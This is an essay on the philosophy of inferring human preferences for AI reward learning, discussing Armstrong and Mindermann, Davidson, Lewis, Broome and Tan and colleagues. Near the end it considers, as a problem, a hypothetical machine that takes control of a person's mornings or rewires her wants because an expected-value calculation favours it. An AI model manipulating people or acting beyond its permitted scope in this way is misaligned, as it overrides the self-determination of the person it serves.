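The word "normative" is just as ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) separates norms for action, which are about what people should do, from norms of being, which are about what states of affairs are good or ought to exist. Some norms for action depend on a goal. Georg Henrik von Wright's example is "If you want to make the hut habitable, you ought to heat it". Someone who would rather sleep outdoors can ignore it. Moral and legal norms usually apply whatever a person's goals are. *Constitutive* rules create the activity they govern. For example, kicking a ball into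 a net counts as scoring only because of the rules of football.

Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption normative if it is about the planner or the reward and can't be learned from observation. An assumption could meet that definition without prescribing any action.

### From "is" to "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann nevertheless connect their result with ethics. They showed that any reward function fits Nora's behaviour if the planner is free to vary. They call this an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further assumption, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought".

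But evidence can also fail to settle purely factual questions. Suppose two diseases cause exactly the same symptoms and need opposite treatments. If no test can tell them apart, a doctor has to rely on something besides the symptoms, such as how common each disease is. Which disease the patient has is still a fact. The theorem similarly shows that behaviour leaves a question open, and this would be true whether the missing information was a norm or a fact about Nora's brain.

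"Nora wants hot tea" is a description, not an "ought", since people can want things they ought not to have. Hume's gap lies between what she wants and what somebody should do about it. It's easy to miss this in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting because their machine maximises whatever reward function it infers, so the same function is both a description of her wants and the machine's objective. The theorem is about the function as a description. Using it as an objective would require the further premise that the machine ought to do what she wants, even if her behaviour had revealed her wants completely.

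A defender of the comparison with Hume could point to the planner instead, since saying that Nora plans badly sounds like criticism. But we can often restate the criticism, as we can von Wright's advice about the hut. Nora wants hot tea, a pot goes cold in an hour, and she leaves the pot for an hour. Someone who thinks hot tea is worthless can accept all of that. The restatement requires us to know already what she wants, so it doesn't help when her choices conflict, as they did over the £10 and the £15.

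Armstrong and Mindermann's term "normative assumptions" covers both sorts of case. They say that these assumptions encode beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. The belief that most people prefer their tea hot is of the first kind, and it describes people. They also argue that humans must share such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, and the theorem applies to human observers too. This is a good argument that people rely on more than what they have learned from watching behaviour, but it doesn't show that the additional assumptions are norms. People also tend to interpret the shading in a picture as though the light came from above, and that is an assumption about where light usually comes from.

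Their evidence about self-assessment is more awkward for someone who wants to keep norms out. They cite a 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig as showing that people's judgements of their own values can shift with the order of the questions. So we can't simply ask Nora which of her choices were mistakes. If there is a fact about which choices were mistakes, order effects are measurement error, and a researcher can reduce them by varying the order. But if her answers in each order are equally good, somebody has to decide which to use, and can't do that just by measuring more carefully.

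### Charity as an ideal and as a theory of people

Donald Davidson thought that rationality enters earlier, in what makes something a belief or a desire. In 1970 he argued that a "constitutive ideal of rationality" governs interpretation and has no counterpart in physics. He drew an analogy with length. Suppose someone reports that rod A is longer than rod B, B longer than C, and C longer than A. We would conclude that he hadn't measured their lengths. Similarly, an interpreter who decides that most of Nora's beliefs are false and most of her choices senseless has probably misinterpreted her. Davidson's principle of charity is to choose the interpretation that does best overall at making her coherent and her beliefs true.

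Many of Davidson's readers, including John McDowell and Ralph Wedgwood, have taken charity to be a normative principle because it appeals to rationality. Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and others reply that it can't be normative because it is constitutive, meaning that it determines which states are beliefs and desires. It doesn't tell Nora what to believe or do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a principle that supports them, that there is no point in having a norm unless people can violate it. Nora can be irrational on a particular morning, but if Davidson is right, she couldn't be irrational about nearly everything and still have beliefs, so there would be no point in a norm against being that irrational.

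This reply seems right, but a designer who relies on charity still has to decide how much rationality to expect. Maximising it gives bad results. On newspaper mornings, Nora counts as more rational if she enjoys pouring away cold tea than if she wanted it hot and forgot. The greedy pair, which rewards her for whatever she does, makes her more rational still. As Armstrong and Mindermann observe, it gives her zero regret in every state, which is the lowest possible.

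Lewis's version of charity avoids this because it doesn't maximise rationality. Elliott distinguishes the ideal standards that people would like to meet from the "near-enough" standards in everyday psychology, which leave room for error. He quotes a letter in which Lewis said that everyday psychology first distinguishes more rational people from less rational ones, and then predicts that people will be modestly rational. Lewis stressed that this distinction was descriptive. An interpreter who followed Lewis would expect Nora to forget things occasionally, because people do.

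A spectator at a chess game can often predict a strong player's moves by looking for good ones, meaning those that improve her chances of winning. He doesn't have to think that she ought to win, or that chess is worth playing. A theory that predicts what people do can use "rational" in the same way, and such a theory can be wrong. If it predicts that Nora will drink her tea hot every day, the pots that go cold are evidence against it.

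For Lewis, however, everyday psychology both describes people and defines what counts as a desire. We can therefore exclude the reversed Nora, who wants to avoid tea and always picks what she likes least, without any claim about what she ought to do. A state that typically leads people to get tea isn't what anyone means by an aversion to tea. The definition still allows for the tennis player, who sometimes does what he dreads.

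The definition leaves open some questions that Davidson's ideal might have settled. It specifies that desires typically lead people towards their objects, but not exactly how often or in what circumstances they fail to. Those details matter for inferring Nora's desires from her behaviour, and Lewis left them to be filled in from what people already tacitly know about one another.

### Does "correct" imply "ought"?

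Kripke's discussion of addition suggests that norms may also be part of content itself. He required that whatever makes it true that someone means addition by "plus" also settle how she *ought* to answer when asked for 68 plus 57. Her dispositions settle only how she *will* answer. If the content of desires were normative in this way, it would be hard to see how any amount of behaviour could determine what they were about.

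In 1989, Paul Boghossian gave the best-known argument for Kripke's requirement. If Nora means green by "green", she uses the word correctly when she applies it to green things and incorrectly when she applies it to anything else. Boghossian concluded that the meaning of her word implies many normative truths about how she should use it. But Nora can't have a duty to call every green thing green, because there are too many. Some philosophers therefore say only that she *may* apply the word to something if and only if it is green.

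Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss reject the step from "correct" to "ought". They agree that words have conditions of correct use, but think "correct" only sorts uses into kinds, such as true and false. Suppose Nora tells her daughter that a red parcel is green so as not to spoil a surprise. What she says is false, but it doesn't follow that she has broken a rule of meaning. She used "green" with its ordinary meaning to get the result she wanted.

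Defenders of Boghossian reply that calling something correct always adds a further claim. Gideon Rosen's example is a pianist who plays the notes of the *Moonlight Sonata*. Someone who calls her performance correct claims both that she played those notes and that playing them is what makes a performance of that piece correct. This may be true of "correct" in general, but it doesn't show that the further claim is about what anyone ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little consensus about whether meaning or content is normative.

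The argument from correctness is even weaker for desires, because desires have satisfaction conditions rather than correctness conditions. If tea would satisfy Nora's desire, it doesn't follow that she ought to get tea, or even that she is permitted to. So a naturalist who could explain which outcomes satisfy her desire would have explained its content, and would have no "ought" left to explain.

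Wedgwood instead proposes that only a person's *rational* dispositions determine the content of her mental states, and he takes rationality to be normative. This would handle the case of the person who forgets to carry, because her tendency to forget isn't rational and so doesn't affect what she means. It would also rule out a naturalistic theory of content that used no evaluative terms. An observer would need to know which of Nora's dispositions were rational before he could say what she wanted.

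Wedgwood's opponents can deny the disputed claim that rationality is normative. But even if Wedgwood is right, an observer might identify Nora's rational dispositions by some natural sign. For example, they might be the ones she has when she is rested and well informed. The observer would need a norm to explain why the sign was a good one, but not to apply it. Allan Gibbard's position also leaves room for measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, he thinks the *concept* of meaning is normative but the property isn't. A machine could then detect what people mean without any assumption about what they ought to say.

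### Maurice's holidays

Norms are harder to keep out when a designer decides what to count as an outcome. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009) begins with what he calls the Humean view that no single preference can be irrational. An extreme Humean holds only this view, while a moderate Humean also holds that some patterns of preference are irrational. Broome argues that the moderate position is untenable.

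His example is Maurice. Offered two options at a time, Maurice chooses a holiday at home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. His preferences seem to form a cycle, which a travel agent could exploit. If Maurice has a ticket to Rome, he will pay £1 to stay at home instead, another £1 to go mountaineering, and a third to go to Rome, which leaves him where he started but £3 poorer.

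Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out how Maurice can defend himself. If he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he will look like a coward. If he stays at home when he could have gone to Rome, he won't. These are two different outcomes, so he has four in all, and he ranks them without a cycle:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

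The redescription also changes what Maurice does at the travel agent's. If he knows that the agent will offer him mountaineering next, staying at home already means avoiding the mountains, so he keeps his ticket to Rome and pays nothing.

Broome worries that anyone can use this defence. If we can divide outcomes more finely whenever somebody's preferences go round in a circle, then nobody's preferences ever do, and the rule against cycles forbids nothing. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, also criticises attempts to save the rules of rationality in this way. Broome suggests two remedies. One is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any division, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. A Humean can't accept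 either remedy, because both imply that it's irrational to care about certain differences.

James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate Humean by asking whether Maurice really cares about the difference. His test is whether Maurice prefers "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. Nobody could offer Maurice that choice, since mountaineering would then be available, but he can still think about it. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for other reasons. She loves skiing and she loves Rome, but going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She seems as reasonable as Maurice, but she may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home in every case. In her case we need to split Rome, rather than home, into two options. Mamou thinks that decision theory assumes a description includes everything relevant to the person choosing, and that we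 need a separate theory of which descriptions do.

A designer who chooses the features of a reward function has the same problem. Suppose he learns from many repetitions of Maurice's three choices. If he scores only home, Rome and mountaineering, the best fit gives all three the same score, and he concludes that Maurice doesn't care where he goes and chooses at random. If he splits home into two options, scores of 15, 10, 5 and 0 predict each choice with a probability of about 99%. If he gives every option a separate score for each pair it appears in, he has six scores and can fit any three choices. But then no choice could conflict with another, and he couldn't use what he learned from one pair to predict the next.

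He can decide between the first two models without asking what it is rational to care about. If Maurice is worried about looking like a coward, we would expect him to stay at home when nobody will find out that he turned down the mountains. If he goes anyway, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete. The features that pass tests like this keep predicting his choices in new situations, and they limit redescription in a way that Broome doesn't mention in his argument.

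The limit isn't always enough. Suppose Maurice is more likely to choose the holiday that the brochure lists first. A model that includes the order of the list will keep predicting his choices from new brochures better than one that leaves it out, but the designer still has to decide whether the order belongs in the reward function or in the planner. Most designers would choose the planner. Maurice might agree if they asked him, and his agreement would be evidence for their choice. If he has no opinion, they are relying on something very like Broome's principle that there is no good reason to care about the order of a list.

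### Expected utility as a finding and as a standard

Tan and colleagues criticise both the claim that people roughly maximise expected utility and the claim that rational agents ought to. The two claims need separate arguments. For example, people misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and their choices depend on how their options are worded. This counts against the first claim but not the second, because a defender of the second claim can say that these people are making mistakes.

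Both claims require preferences to be *complete*, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Tan and colleagues doubt this. They describe someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may not prefer either option, but that doesn't make her indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 for staying would make her prefer to stay, and it probably wouldn't. A single reward function can't represent her attitude, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Tan and colleagues cite experiments that have found incomplete preferences in real people, so completeness describes people only approximately at best.

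As a standard, completeness rests partly on arguments like the one about Maurice and the travel agent. Suppose the woman is about to stay and receive the £100. She has no preference against emigrating, so she might agree to emigrate instead, and then, for the same reason, agree to swap back to staying without the £100. She would have lost £100 for nothing. Thornley pointed out in 2023 that she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up staying with the £100, she refuses to stay without it. Tan and colleagues conclude that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. The rule does require her to remember what she has turned down, and someone could argue that it is odd for past offers to matter. But it shows that incomplete preferences don't by themselves make her exploitable.

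A machine that can't wait has to choose, and by choosing it ranks the options whether or not the person does. In many cases, though, it can ask her or keep both options open. If a designer gives the two countries equal scores, a tiny benefit on either side is enough to decide her future, and she doesn't think it should be.

Tan and colleagues suggest replacing noisy rationality with *resource rationality*, the idea that many apparent errors come from a sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Nora might follow a habit, for instance, because working out the best action each morning would take more effort than it was worth. Psychologists can test the hypothesis's predictions, such as that people will rely on habit more when they are short of time. Tan and colleagues also think it may avoid the problem with simplicity that Armstrong and Mindermann found, because it limits the kinds of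 error to expect.

Tan and colleagues add that their account has normative appeal, since it tries to make sense of people as rational creatures and also forgives their mistakes. This seems a good reason to hope that the account is true, but not to believe it. The normative appeal also affects how they would use the evidence. They would give more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought, and would associate preferences with how people would act if they were more reflective and better informed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, however, treat quick choices as a sign of a strong preference. Suppose Nora grabs a biscuit at once and then decides, after an hour's thought, to give up sugar. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues would take the quick choice as a sign that she strongly prefers the biscuit, while Tan and colleagues would give more weight to her decision about sugar. More data could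 show which decision better predicts what she does next week. Even if the choice of the biscuit is the better predictor, as it might well be, Tan and colleagues would still have a reason to side with the decision about sugar.

### Should a machine serve what it finds?

Expected utility theory describes how people should satisfy their preferences, but Tan and colleagues object that it doesn't cover which preferences are acceptable. Preference inference has the same limit. If a machine correctly infers that Nora wants to read her neighbour's post, observing her further won't show that the machine should steam open the envelopes. Tan and colleagues think a machine should follow the standards of a good assistant, which would presumably forbid opening them.

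Wants that harm nobody else also cause problems. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can change how a person behaves, through anything from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. By their definition, the machine *overrides* the person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. Suppose hot tea is worth 1 to Nora and she forgets it on three mornings in ten, so that an average morning is worth 0.7. A machine that took control of her mornings could raise this to 1. It would have a reason to do so even if it had inferred her wants perfectly, and a stronger reason the worse she planned. By the same definition, leaving her alone could count as overriding her, because it leaves her with a regret of 0.3. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet contain concepts such as self-determination.

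Uncertainty can make this worse. Suppose Nora would get 60 points in a year from the things she wants now. The machine could instead make her want to stare at a wall, which she could do for all 8,760 hours of the year at a point an hour. She would still happen to get 20 points' worth of what she wants now. The machine is 99% sure that her present wants are her real ones, but thinks there is a 1% chance that whatever she pursued after the change would be what she really wanted. Its expected score for changing her is

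0.01 × 8,760 + 0.99 × 20 ≈ 107

which is more than 60. It would leave her alone only if it put that chance below about 0.5%. Most people would object to the change without asking whether the right figure was 1% or 0.4%.

One answer is that Nora wants to run her own life, and that a better inference would have included this. That's a good answer if she does want this, as most people do, and adding it to the reward function would correct the description of what she wants. But the machine would then weigh her independence against hot tea and everything else, and could still take control if the benefits were large enough. Someone who thinks it mustn't take control, however large the benefits, is proposing a limit on what anyone may do to Nora rather than a correction to the description of what she wants.

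### What testing can settle

Each part of a method combines assumptions that researchers could check with choices that they can't. To separate them, we can imagine two designers who agree about everything Nora would do, say and feel in any situation. If they could still disagree about how to build the machine, their disagreement is about a norm or a convention. The table leaves out conventions that make no difference to how the machine treats her, such as the zero point of a utility scale.

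| Part of the method | What it assumes | What evidence could test it | Does a norm remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome space | The features include everything the principal cares about | New choices that vary one feature at a time, including choices that nobody else will know about | Sometimes: whether to serve her sensitivity to something like the order of a list |
| Planner | Her wants lead to action in a particular way | Tasks in which researchers already know what people want, and studies of how the brain makes decisions | Yes, when her choices conflict and she hasn't disowned any of them |
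| Noise | Slips are random, and costly slips are rarer | Raising the stakes, adding a third option and timing her answers | Usually not, unless the "noise" includes changes of mood that she might want the machine to respect |
| Beliefs | She knows where her actions lead, or the observer knows what she believes | Asking her, offering bets and giving her new information | Not about what she believes, but there is one about whether to follow a request that rests on a false belief |
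| Prior | Some wants are more common than others | Choices in new environments, and what people say they want | Not if it only estimates how common wants are, but yes if it leaves some out as unacceptable |
| Pooling of people | One score can stand for everybody's answers | Recording who gave each answer, and checking whether they were answering the same question | Yes, whenever people want different things and the machine can't satisfy them all |
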